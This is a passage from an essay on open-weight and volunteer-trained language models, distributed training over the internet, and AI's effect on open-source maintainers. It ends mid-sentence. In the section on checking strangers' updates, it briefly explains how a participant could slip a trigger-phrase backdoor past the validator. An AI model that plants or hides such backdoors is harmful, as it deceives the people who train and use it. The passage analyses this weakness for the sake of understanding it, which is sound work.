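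The correction weakens Alexander's argument about Dr. Amoral, who can download a finished model today but can't build a stronger one without a great deal of money. Publishing weights therefore adds few new teams to the race at the frontier. Publishing the science behind a model can still make the race closer, because it mainly helps well-funded competitors that already have the compute. The early debate mostly treated this as the same as publishing weights, but the distinction matters because published weights help everyone who wants to use a model, including people who want to misuse it. The high cost of training doesn't protect against misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't need to build a better model first.

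It also weakens the case OpenAI's founders made for openness. If only a few organisations can afford to train the next model, giving everyone a copy of the current one doesn't give them comparable power, and the AIs that were supposed to hold one another in check will be unequally strong. Bostrom predicted that if hardware were scarce, influence would follow existing wealth. That seems closer to what happened than Musk's hope that everyone would have AI powers.

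"Not improve upon it" is too strong, though, because users can fine-tune an open-weight model or distill it by training another model on its outputs. But they mostly cannot surpass the best existing models this way. That could change if a released model could do most of the research needed to build its successor. The people running it would still need a great deal of compute, but they would no longer need to hire a laboratory's worth of researchers.

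## BLOOM, OLMo and Apertus: models trained by public and volunteer groups

Few volunteers can afford to train a large language model, but some groups outside the big AI companies have done it on computers that a company, a government or a charity paid for. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that formed online in 2020, was an early example. In 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters (another name for weights), together with the training code and data. Lee and colleagues say it was the first to call such a release "open source". EleutherAI also published a large collection of training text, the Pile, and a set of tests that other developers still build on. It depended on the cloud company CoreWeave for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI training.

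### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was a much larger attempt. It began in late 2020, when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, started talking to the French public bodies that own and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. They agreed to train a multilingual model about the size of GPT-3, and the state granted the computing time.

More than 1,200 people registered for the BigScience project. Its own case study, *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), could trace direct contributions to the published work from 365 of them. The participants lived in 38 countries, and most of the 24 who answered a closing survey were unpaid. Participants chose which working groups to join and could start new ones, so the number of groups grew from 10 to 30, on subjects from engineering and data sources to law. The work before and after the training run was peer production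 in Benkler's sense.

The result was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. It was trained on 366 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that the final run took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs and used 1,082,990 GPU hours. BigScience valued the computing grant at about €3 million. The final run caused about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, and trial runs and testing caused most of the rest.

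BigScience wrote an ethical charter that committed it to inclusion and diversity, openness and reproducibility, and responsibility. Participants adopted the final text through a questionnaire, which left less room for nuance but reached people who had no time for the debates. The charter shaped BLOOM's licence, which lets anyone use the model for free except in 13 ways. The same restrictions apply to models that people fine-tune or distil from it. BLOOM therefore fails the Open Source Initiative's test, which requires that people be free to use a model for any purpose. The restrictions are only legal, so BigScience can't stop somebody who has downloaded the weights from ignoring them.

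Formally, BigScience decided by consensus, and groups were supposed to address every concern from the people a decision affected before moving on. But the project had no legal entity, no staff of its own and money only for compute, and the grant set the deadline for preparing the training data. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem with its own resources, including a full-time and a part-time project manager. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, think it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help. The volunteers had a real say, but Hugging Face had a lot of influence whenever time ran short, and the French state had already decided how much compute there would be.

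BLOOM was about two years behind the closed models of its day. On HELM, Stanford University's set of English-language tests, it was roughly as accurate as the first version of GPT-3, from 2020, and less accurate than newer closed models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. This was partly because only about 30% of its training text was English. On a set of programming problems, BLOOM solved 15.5% on the first try. OpenAI's Codex, a much smaller model that specialised in code, had solved 28.8% a year earlier. GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth of BLOOM's parameters and a far smaller team, solved 15.4%.

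### OLMo: one institute that publishes everything

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. It trains the OLMo models with its own staff and some academic partners, and publishes nearly everything. For the first version it used LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, through a partnership acknowledged in *OLMo* (2024). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Arora, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a second generation with up to 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens. Ai2 also has public money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science.

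Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and an improved version, Olmo 3.1, in December. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger Olmo 3 model, again with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU hour, that cost $2.75 million. This figure covers one run of a recipe the team had already developed. It excludes salaries, the extra training for Olmo 3.1 and most of the research behind the recipe.

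Ai2 published the training text, the code, the logs and copies of the model from every stage. Researchers can therefore trace a chain of reasoning back to the text it may have come from, which restores some of the ability to find the cause of a fault. But fixing the fault at its source means paying to train the model again.

Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, where OLMo 2 had scored 0.9%. The two models are the same size and were trained on similar amounts of text, so nearly all of the gain must have come from better data and methods, above all from training the model to reason at length before it answers. Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was trained on about six times as much text, scored 70.9%. Olmo 3.1 scored lower than Qwen on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (57.5% against 67.3%).

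Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo only with other downloadable models. That August, OpenAI had reported that its closed model GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the same AIME contest. Each developer ran its own tests, so the exact gap is uncertain, but Olmo was clearly behind, even though AIME is one of its stronger benchmarks.

Ai2's releases in late 2026 were smaller. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which researchers can study on modest hardware. A day later, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes research reports. According to the Japanese technology site Gigazine, its research ability rivals that of models about 100 times larger. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* calls the model fully open, but Ai2 made it by further training Qwen3.5-4B, another of Alibaba's models. Alibaba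 doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can inspect only the part of the training that Ai2 did.

Ai2 decides what goes into each model. Outsiders have no vote, though they can start a fork from any intermediate stage.

### Apertus: public universities and a public supercomputer

Apertus comes from three publicly funded Swiss institutions: the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, whose Alps supercomputer the project used. It released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, name three academic leads, a core team of 17 and about 70 further contributors. The project had far fewer people than BigScience and a more conventional line of authority.

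The larger model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues call it the first fully open model at that scale. They used up to 4,096 GPUs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering their own model, gives the total as about 6 million GPU hours. At Ai2's price of $2 an hour, that would be $12 million, although the Swiss team used a slightly newer chip.

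The team put much of its effort into the data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The team collected the opt-outs in force in January 2025 and applied them to older copies of the web too, so it removed pages even if their owners had objected only recently. It also trained the model with the Goldfish objective. A model normally learns to predict every token in a text, but this method gives it no feedback on some tokens, so it never learns the whole passage and has trouble reciting it. In the team's tests, this prevented word-for-word recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

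Hernández-Cano and colleagues claim that Apertus has the best results of any fully open model of its size on multilingual tests. But it is weak at the kind of reasoning companies now compete on. Ettinger and colleagues measured its score at 27.9% on GPQA, where guessing among the four answers would give 25%, and at 0.1% on the 2025 AIME, where OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5. The Apertus measurements come from Ai2, which has an interest in its own model looking better, and Apertus was tuned to answer directly rather than to reason at length. Still, the closed models of the same year were better choices for difficult mathematics or science.

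### How large the compute gap is

A standard approximation for the compute of a training run is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, training takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For Apertus this gives

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

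| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Most GPUs at once | GPU hours | Operations ($6ND$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 384 | 1.08 million | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | about 5.8 trillion | 1,024 | 1.38 million | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4,096 | about 6 million | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

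The GPU hours aren't directly comparable, because the chips of 2025 did several times as much work per hour as BLOOM's.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, a closed model released two months before Apertus. That is roughly 80 times as much as Apertus and 450 times as much as Olmo 3. Apertus took 6 million GPU hours to train, or 61 days if all 4,096 of the Swiss GPUs ran throughout. At the same speed, those GPUs would need about 13 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

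The gap already existed in 2022. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in the same summer as BLOOM, used $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 54 times BLOOM's compute. Over the next three years, the compute used in the largest public run grew 16-fold, but the companies stayed at least as far ahead. Both frontier figures are outside estimates, because neither company has published its own. They could easily be wrong by enough to change whether the gap looks stable or growing, but only a very large error would eliminate it.

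Some models from large companies take less compute than this. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, only about 1.5 times as many as Olmo 3. But OpenAI could draw on experience with much larger models, and the GPU hours don't reflect that experience.

The ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models, argues that a developer needs clusters of at least 10,000 H100-class GPUs to lead even among open models. It warns against splitting the money among many small projects, because none would have enough compute in one place. The heads of Hugging Face and Ai2 signed its appeal. Their organisations might benefit from the spending, but they also know better than most what the smaller efforts could and couldn't do.

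### Why more people did not close the gap

Volunteers could not divide up BLOOM's training run the way they divide up work on an operating system kernel, because each step depended on the one before. The software took a batch of about 4 million tokens, measured how badly the model predicted them, and adjusted the weights slightly. It then did the same with the next batch, starting from the new weights. Going through 366 billion tokens at that rate takes roughly 87,000 updates, which have to be done in order.

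Le Scao and colleagues kept several copies of BLOOM, gave each copy different text, and divided each copy's layers among many GPUs. All the copies had to exchange results at the end of every step, so the GPUs sat in one building with very fast connections. Some projects now try to do this over the internet with private computers. A few engineers can look after a run like BLOOM's. One or two GPUs failed in a typical week, and the system switched to spare machines and resumed from a version saved within the previous three hours. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model, but they wanted more people involved for the sake of responsibility and inclusion.

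The training run also commits everyone to decisions made before it starts. While BLOOM was training, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used, and that around 20 tokens per parameter would be better. BLOOM was on course for about two. By then BigScience could not make the model smaller, and it didn't have the text or compute to train on ten times as many tokens, so it continued the run and added 25 billion tokens of repeated text. A software project that learned of a comparable design mistake could have rewritten the affected part and kept the rest.

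Contributors can't patch a finished model's weights one piece at a time. Fine-tuning a model to correct one kind of answer changes weights that also affect other answers, so a maintainer would have to retest the whole model to find out what else had changed. If a hundred people each submitted a fine-tuned copy, the maintainer would have no dependable way to combine their improvements.

Olmo 3 is a partial exception. Late in its training, Ettinger and colleagues ran two versions in parallel and then merged their weights. Separately trained weights can therefore be combined, at least when one team plans both runs and trains them in much the same way. This doesn't show that a project could accept changes from strangers, and each version needed 512 GPUs.

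Compute is therefore the main limit. Another thousand volunteers would have given BigScience more ideas and labour, but it would still have had only 384 GPUs. Better methods help, as the jump from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3.1 shows, but companies can also use any method that Ai2 publishes.

### What outsiders could do

Many people could help with the work around the training run. BigScience let any group of three or more fluent speakers add a language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how the text was processed. Volunteers listed 252 sources, many at hackathons, and fluent speakers set the filters for their own languages. At other hackathons, participants wrote more than 2,000 prompts for over 170 existing datasets, and BigScience used this material to teach models to follow instructions. These tasks met Benkler's conditions for peer production well.

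The volunteers' care did not always make up for a lack of text. BigScience still took 38% of its data from an existing web collection. BLOOM translated well between many pairs of languages, including Hindi to English, where it beat an older specialised translation model. But it scored close to zero between Swahili and Yoruba, because its training data had too little text in either language. Apertus was trained on text in far more languages, 1,811 in total, and about 40% of that text is non-English. The team also tested it on many African languages that they believe no developers of open models had considered before.

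BigScience's work on data governance had mixed results. It asked some owners for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate so that it could treat each one according to its terms. It also designed an international body in which the people and institutions behind the data would have a say over its use, but didn't have time to set it up before training began. Because of privacy and licensing, BigScience could share only 223 of the 498 datasets, and it asked researchers to apply for access to the rest. BLOOM is therefore not quite a fully open model. The Swiss team avoided some of this difficulty by using only openly available data, but this meant leaving out text that less scrupulous developers use.

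The groups also built on one another's work. BigScience extended EleutherAI's tests for its own evaluations. Because Ai2 had published the recipe for OLMo 2, Hernández-Cano and colleagues could test their design for Apertus partly by repeating the early training of two small OLMo 2 models. They found that their changes made training 30–40% more efficient. They released Apertus with its code and copies saved during training, so the next group can test it too. This is close to what Raymond hoped for, with strangers checking and improving a published design. But a 40% gain is small compared with an 80-fold difference in compute, and a company that adopts the same improvement saves far more computing time.

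## Training one model on many computers across the internet

BigScience, Ai2 and the Swiss universities each needed a large cluster of GPUs in one place, which somebody had to lend or pay for. Several companies are trying to train models without such a cluster, using GPUs that belong to different owners and are connected over the ordinary internet. If this works for large models, a public project might gather computing power from strangers, much as the Linux project gathers code.

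### Why the machines usually sit together

In ordinary training, as in BLOOM's run, copies of the model exchange gradients after every step. They average these gradients and all make the same change, so they stay identical. A gradient has one number for each weight, showing how that weight should change, so it is about as big as the model itself. Fast cables inside a data centre can move that much data in seconds, but internet bandwidth is about 100 to 1,000 times lower, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet.

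Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and each number in the gradient takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. One update is then 140 GB. At 100 megabits a second, sending it takes

$$\frac{140 \times 10^{9} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{100 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} = 11{,}200 \text{ seconds} \approx 3.1 \text{ hours.}$$

BLOOM needed about 87,000 updates. At 3.1 hours each, a run of that length would spend 31 years just sending them.

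### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way for sites to exchange results much less often. They work at Google DeepMind, which also has an interest in linking its own data centres. The method goes in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and has its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, 500 in the main experiment. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights).
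3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and sends only this net change.
4. A second optimiser averages the net changes from all the sites and uses the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site gets the updated model and starts the next round.

With $k$ sites, $\theta^{(t-1)}$ for the shared weights at the start of round $t$ and $\theta_i^{(t)}$ for the weights that site $i$ ends up with, the average net change is

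$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right).$$

The second optimiser updates the shared weights using $\Delta^{(t)}$ and Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier rounds. Changes that agree across rounds therefore build up, while conflicting ones fade. Simply averaging the sites' weights worked poorly in the experiments.

DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In the main experiment, eight sites still reached a lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than ordinary training with the same time and compute, 15.02 against 15.30. Exchanging every 1,000 steps rather than every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training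 over the internet scale?* (2025) draws on later tests in which going from one site to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, suppose each site also compresses its update to a quarter of the size, or 35 GB. The site sends an update once every 500 steps, which takes about 47 minutes. Sending an uncompressed update after every step would take 65 days for the same 500 steps. If each step takes 40 seconds, the 500 steps take 5.6 hours and the upload adds about 14%, although the site then has to download the result too.

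DiLoCo still limits who can join, because each site has to hold the whole model, and 140 GB of weights is far more than a gaming GPU can store.

### The main runs

The start-up Prime Intellect has released three INTELLECT models, but only INTELLECT-1 is a clear case of training a model from scratch over the internet. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training ran on up to 14 sites with a total of 112 GPUs. The sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, and Prime Intellect had to approve each participant.

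Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by training QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computing but little communication between machines, because a copy of the model that is a few updates old can still produce useful attempts. More than 800 machines took part, and the network producing the attempts used four times as much compute as the machines updating the weights, according to Epoch AI. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, so it is not evidence for distributed training.

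The start-up Nous Research runs a network called Psyche. Approved participants used it to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on 1.2 trillion tokens. Their optimiser sends the larger changes first and accumulates the smaller ones until they add up to enough to be worth sending.

The company Covenant AI went further by letting strangers join without approval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on the company's Templar network that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. The software accepted at most 20 updates per round and used 16.9 on average.

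Covenant AI's method combines DiLoCo's rounds with much stronger compression. A participant splits its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds these to 2 bits. It also sends each kept number's position in the block, which takes 12 bits. This makes a block about 146 times smaller, reducing it from 131,072 bits (4,096 × 32) to 896 (64 × 14). The participant adds most of what it left out to its next update, so small changes can still reach the model eventually.

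Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their GPUs were busy roughly 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second, but each compressed update is about 2 GB, and fetching 19 of them at that speed would take 10 minutes. The 70 seconds makes sense if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, which would require a much faster connection than most homes have.

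The table compares the three models trained over the internet with two trained in ordinary clusters. Lidin and colleagues measured all the scores. MMLU is an exam with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Training | Participants | Parameters | Tokens | Operations ($6ND$) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | Approved | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 32.7% |
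| Consilience | Internet | Approved | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | Open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | None | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | None | 70 billion | 2 trillion | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is good evidence that slow connections and unknown participants needn't ruin a model of this size. Comparing its scores with those of other models doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models were trained on different text. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023, on some tests, such as choosing the most sensible ending for a passage (80.6% against 84.3%). By the $6ND$ estimate, training Covenant-72B took slightly more compute than BLOOM, less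 than half as much as Olmo 3 and about a thirteenth as much as Apertus.

0G Labs (2026), a competitor, disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest such run. It says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology it had developed with the phone company China Mobile. In March 2026 it began training the model again in public and promised to release the weights and test results when it finished. Parameter count is a poor way to rank these runs, since a large model can be undertrained.

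Newer runs have tried to include smaller machines. Pluralis splits the model so that each computer holds only some of the layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. In June 2026 it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs, some of them gaming cards, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the approach. This lets more people help, but a contributor who holds only a few layers doesn't get a usable copy of the model.

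In late September, a team called Chutes announced that it had trained a model of the same size on gaming GPUs for $6,500, according to the press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (BrandingBuzz.Agency, 2026). At Olmo 3's cost per operation, $6,500 would pay for training a model this size on about 55 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of what Olmo 3 was trained on. Gaming GPUs may be cheaper per operation, but probably not by enough to make this more than a demonstration.

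### Checking and paying strangers

The INTELLECT-1 and Consilience training runs kept out bad participants mostly by limiting who could join. Covenant AI couldn't do that, so it used a system called Gauntlet to check each round's updates.

Participants upload their updates to cloud storage, where a program called the validator can read them. The validator quickly checks whether each participant is online and working from the current version of the model. It then applies some of the updates to the model one at a time and measures how much better or worse the model predicts a small sample of text. Testing every update in every round would take too long, so the validator keeps a running ranking of participants, similar to a chess rating.

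Gauntlet also has to catch participants who copy someone else's update to get paid. Each participant is assigned its own text to train on, and the resulting update should improve the model more on that text than on a random sample. If it helps more on the random sample, the participant gets a negative score. The validator selects the best updates, which all participants download and combine. Rescaling each update first prevents anyone from taking over the model by sending an enormous one. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 updates went into the model, though the cap of 20 excluded some that may have been fine.

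Participants earned money through Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions kept by many computers) with its own digital currency, TAO. Bittensor consists of "subnets" that each reward people for a particular kind of work, and Templar was one of them. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* explains that the software continually creates new TAO and directs it to subnets according to how much TAO people have staked (committed) to each. Pay therefore depends partly on investors' support for the subnet and on the market price of the tokens.

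Gauntlet is better suited to catching laziness and faults than to catching a patient attacker. Someone could do the assigned training but hide a small extra change in the update, such as one that makes the model behave differently when a certain phrase appears in its input. The update could pass because the model would still predict ordinary text better. Nobody could find the hidden change by reading the update, as a Linux reviewer might by reading code.

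### How far internet training can scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, used about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, still roughly 1,050 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Epoch AI also estimated that Templar was running at $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The speed estimate looks too high, because the batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues later published imply about $7 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second for an average round, which would be about 4,000 times less than a frontier data centre.

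However, the compute used in the largest internet training runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier runs has recently grown 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to prevent this soon, because developers can still combine several ways of using less of it. Getting enough GPUs is the harder problem.

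Two older networks give an idea of how much people might contribute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could do about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but not a frontier model of 2025. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money spent on AI could support a training run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations, six times the estimate for Grok 4.

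Epoch AI concludes from these examples that distributed networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and that fast growth could last another three to six years. It doesn't expect the networks to catch up with AI companies this decade. Bitcoin seems an optimistic comparison, since its miners don't compete with AI companies for the same chips. AI companies can outbid a volunteer network for GPUs, and they get more out of each one by keeping them in one place.

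### Who controls a distributed run

Advocates say distributed training takes power away from big companies. Fair Observer describes a network of independent contributors as a third competitor in the AI race, alongside the United States and China. Lidin and colleagues write that open participation can democratise the training of large models. Strangers supplied the compute for Covenant-72B, but they had very little say over the model.

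Covenant AI and its research partners designed the model, chose the training text and wrote the software. When progress slowed late in the run, they adjusted how much each update changed the shared model. Participants could join or leave, but they all did the same task on text assigned to them. Taking part was closer to renting out a machine than to peer production in Benkler's sense, where people pick the work they are best at.

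Few people could have joined, because Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight B200 GPUs, which are expensive data-centre chips. The count of 70 participants is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues call it a minimum because a network identity can pass to a new owner, but the true number could be lower because one owner can hold several identities.

Control over payment was even more concentrated. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, as of mid-2026 three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation controlled changes to the protocol, and token holders had no vote on the blockchain. They used to have a limited one through a "Senate" of leading delegates, which an older page, also titled Bittensor's *Governance*, described in December 2024. The Senate had to approve the foundation's proposals by a majority, but Bittensor has since removed it. Anyone who holds enough of the keys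 can now change the code, although Opentensor Foundation's *The Bittensor Delegates Charter* describes openness and decentralisation as "immutably written into its code".

Bittensor plans to bring voting back. Its *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, would let a selected group of up to 20 people make proposals. If two of the three keyholders approved a proposal, it would take effect unless at least 51% of up to 32 voters rejected it within a day or two. Sixteen voting seats would go to accounts with large stakes of TAO and 16 to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. People would get no seat for supplying GPUs, so the three keyholders would mostly be sharing control with a few wealthy accounts. Blockworks reports that co-founder Jacob Steeves aims for full decentralisation by around December 2027.

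Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after announcing its model. The company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of controlling the three keyholders, stopping the token payments to Covenant AI's subnets and selling tokens to pressure the company. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Steeves responded without addressing these claims, and that TAO fell 15% within two hours of Covenant AI announcing its departure. Bittensor's own documents confirm that a few keyholders had the power Dare complained about, though he was a party to the quarrel and his account of Steeves's motives may be unfair.

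Covenant AI had published its model's weights, including versions saved during training, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Covenant or anyone else can therefore fork the model and use it outside Bittensor. But a fork doesn't receive the new tokens Bittensor issues, so whoever wants to train a successor has to find another way to pay for the GPUs. Publishing the weights also didn't give anyone a vote on what Bittensor funds next.

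### Rules that rely on large data centres

Governments that want to control the training of dangerous models can start with large data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes are easy to detect and belong to only a few organisations. If thousands of people could train a powerful model on scattered machines, rules enforced through data centres would not reach it. This problem is serious because the model would probably have open weights. In runs like Covenant-72B, every participant already holds a full copy of the model, so nobody could withdraw it.

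Much of companies' own distributed training is less of a problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a training run could use 10 gigawatts of power across a dozen sites. A company might split a run this way because no single place could supply enough power. But each site would still be enormous, and a government could find it and its owner about as easily as if all the training happened in one place.

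Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that the danger from training over the internet hasn't arrived, and Epoch AI's forecast supports this for frontier models. That is reassuring only if the danger is confined to frontier models. Better methods and chips make any given level of ability easier to reach, so a network could stay years behind the frontier and still eventually train a model that helps people cause serious harm. Epoch AI also expects such networks not to trail very far behind, and concludes that they limit how much governments can achieve by regulating large data centres.

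A government could also regulate the organisations that coordinate a run. Covenant AI's participants exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, a large company, and a validator decided whose work counted. Three keys controlled the blockchain that paid them. A court order to Cloudflare, or to whoever ran the validator or held the keys, might have stopped or delayed the run, so the concentration of power that Dare objected to also gives regulators someone to hold responsible. Finding someone to hold responsible will become harder if Bittensor decentralises as planned. A network could also move its storage and validator to a country that doesn't enforce such regulation, and the participants could continue from their latest copy of the model.

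## Open-source software projects since AI began writing and breaking code

Training a large model is a poor fit for volunteers, but Raymond and Benkler were writing about ordinary software, and AI has now changed that too. AI tools can write patches and find bugs, the two things open projects have always wanted from strangers. In some respects these projects are doing better than ever, as would be expected if they had mainly been short of labour. But maintainers still have to check each submission, and they now receive many more of them.

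### Contributions that are cheap to send

A maintainer who receives a change from a stranger has to check whether it works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it belongs in the project. Writing a plausible patch used to take hours and some knowledge of the code, which limited the number of submissions and suggested that the sender was serious. Now someone who has never read the code can get a patch from an AI tool in seconds, with neat documentation. OpenChain Project's *Surviving the AI Slopageddon* (2026) gives the example of 1,000 lines of code that AI produces instantly but a person needs hours to check for security holes. Benkler's theory requires that combining contributions takes little effort. Open projects met this condition partly because the work of writing a patch put off most people who would have sent a bad one.

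Jannis Leidel started Jazzband, a collective that maintained Python software, to spread the stress of maintenance. Everyone who joined could change the code directly, which left it unusually exposed to bad AI-generated changes. It grew to 3,135 members and 84 projects. In March 2026, more than ten years after starting it, Leidel announced that it would close (Jazzband, 2026). He said a flood of AI-generated changes and bug reports had made shared access unsafe, and that only one in ten AI-generated changes met project standards.

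However, he also described problems much older than the flood. Every project transfer and permission change went through him. Volunteers offered to help run things and then drifted away, which he blamed on his own lack of organisation. He had said publicly in 2021 that Jazzband couldn't last without serious funding, and projects had already begun to leave. Django Commons, which took over several of them, is also a collective but has five administrators. So Jazzband's end is good evidence against giving every newcomer write access, but weaker evidence that AI is destroying open projects in general.

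Curl is a program and code library for moving data over networks. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counts 1,465 people whose changes have gone into it and more than twenty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Curl used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. AI made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that didn't exist, and the bounty gave people a reason to try. By the time the bounty ended, according to Jazzband, curl's team was confirming fewer than 5% of the reports it had to investigate.

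According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg tried other measures before curl ended the bounty at the start of February 2026. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

The worthless reports then mostly stopped. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that nearly every report showed signs of AI, but his team was again confirming about 15–16% of them. Removing the reward probably helped, but AI tools were also improving, and nobody can tell from one project's figures how much each contributed. Maintainers from dozens of other large projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend when Stenberg polled them.

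The better reports were in one way harder on the maintainers, who could not dismiss them. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that by late May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For each one, the team has to verify the claim, judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, work out when the flaw appeared and explain it to the public. Stenberg, who already worked about fifty hours a week on curl, was now working longer than ever and spending almost all of his days on these reports, and his wife had begun to worry.

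### The model behind "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

Projects could also lose the attention that supports them. In "vibe coding", a person tells an AI agent what software they want, and the agent chooses and assembles the parts, many of which are open source. The person may never find out which projects the agent used. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argues that this cuts off the rewards maintainers get from being noticed, such as reputation, consulting work and customers for paid versions. One of its examples is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Downloads have kept rising, but Tailwind's creator says that visits to the documentation fell by about 40% from early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%.

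In their economic model, each user picks a software package and then uses it either directly or through an AI agent. If $\zeta$ is how productive the AI route is compared with direct use, and $\theta$ is how readily people switch between the two, the share who go through AI is

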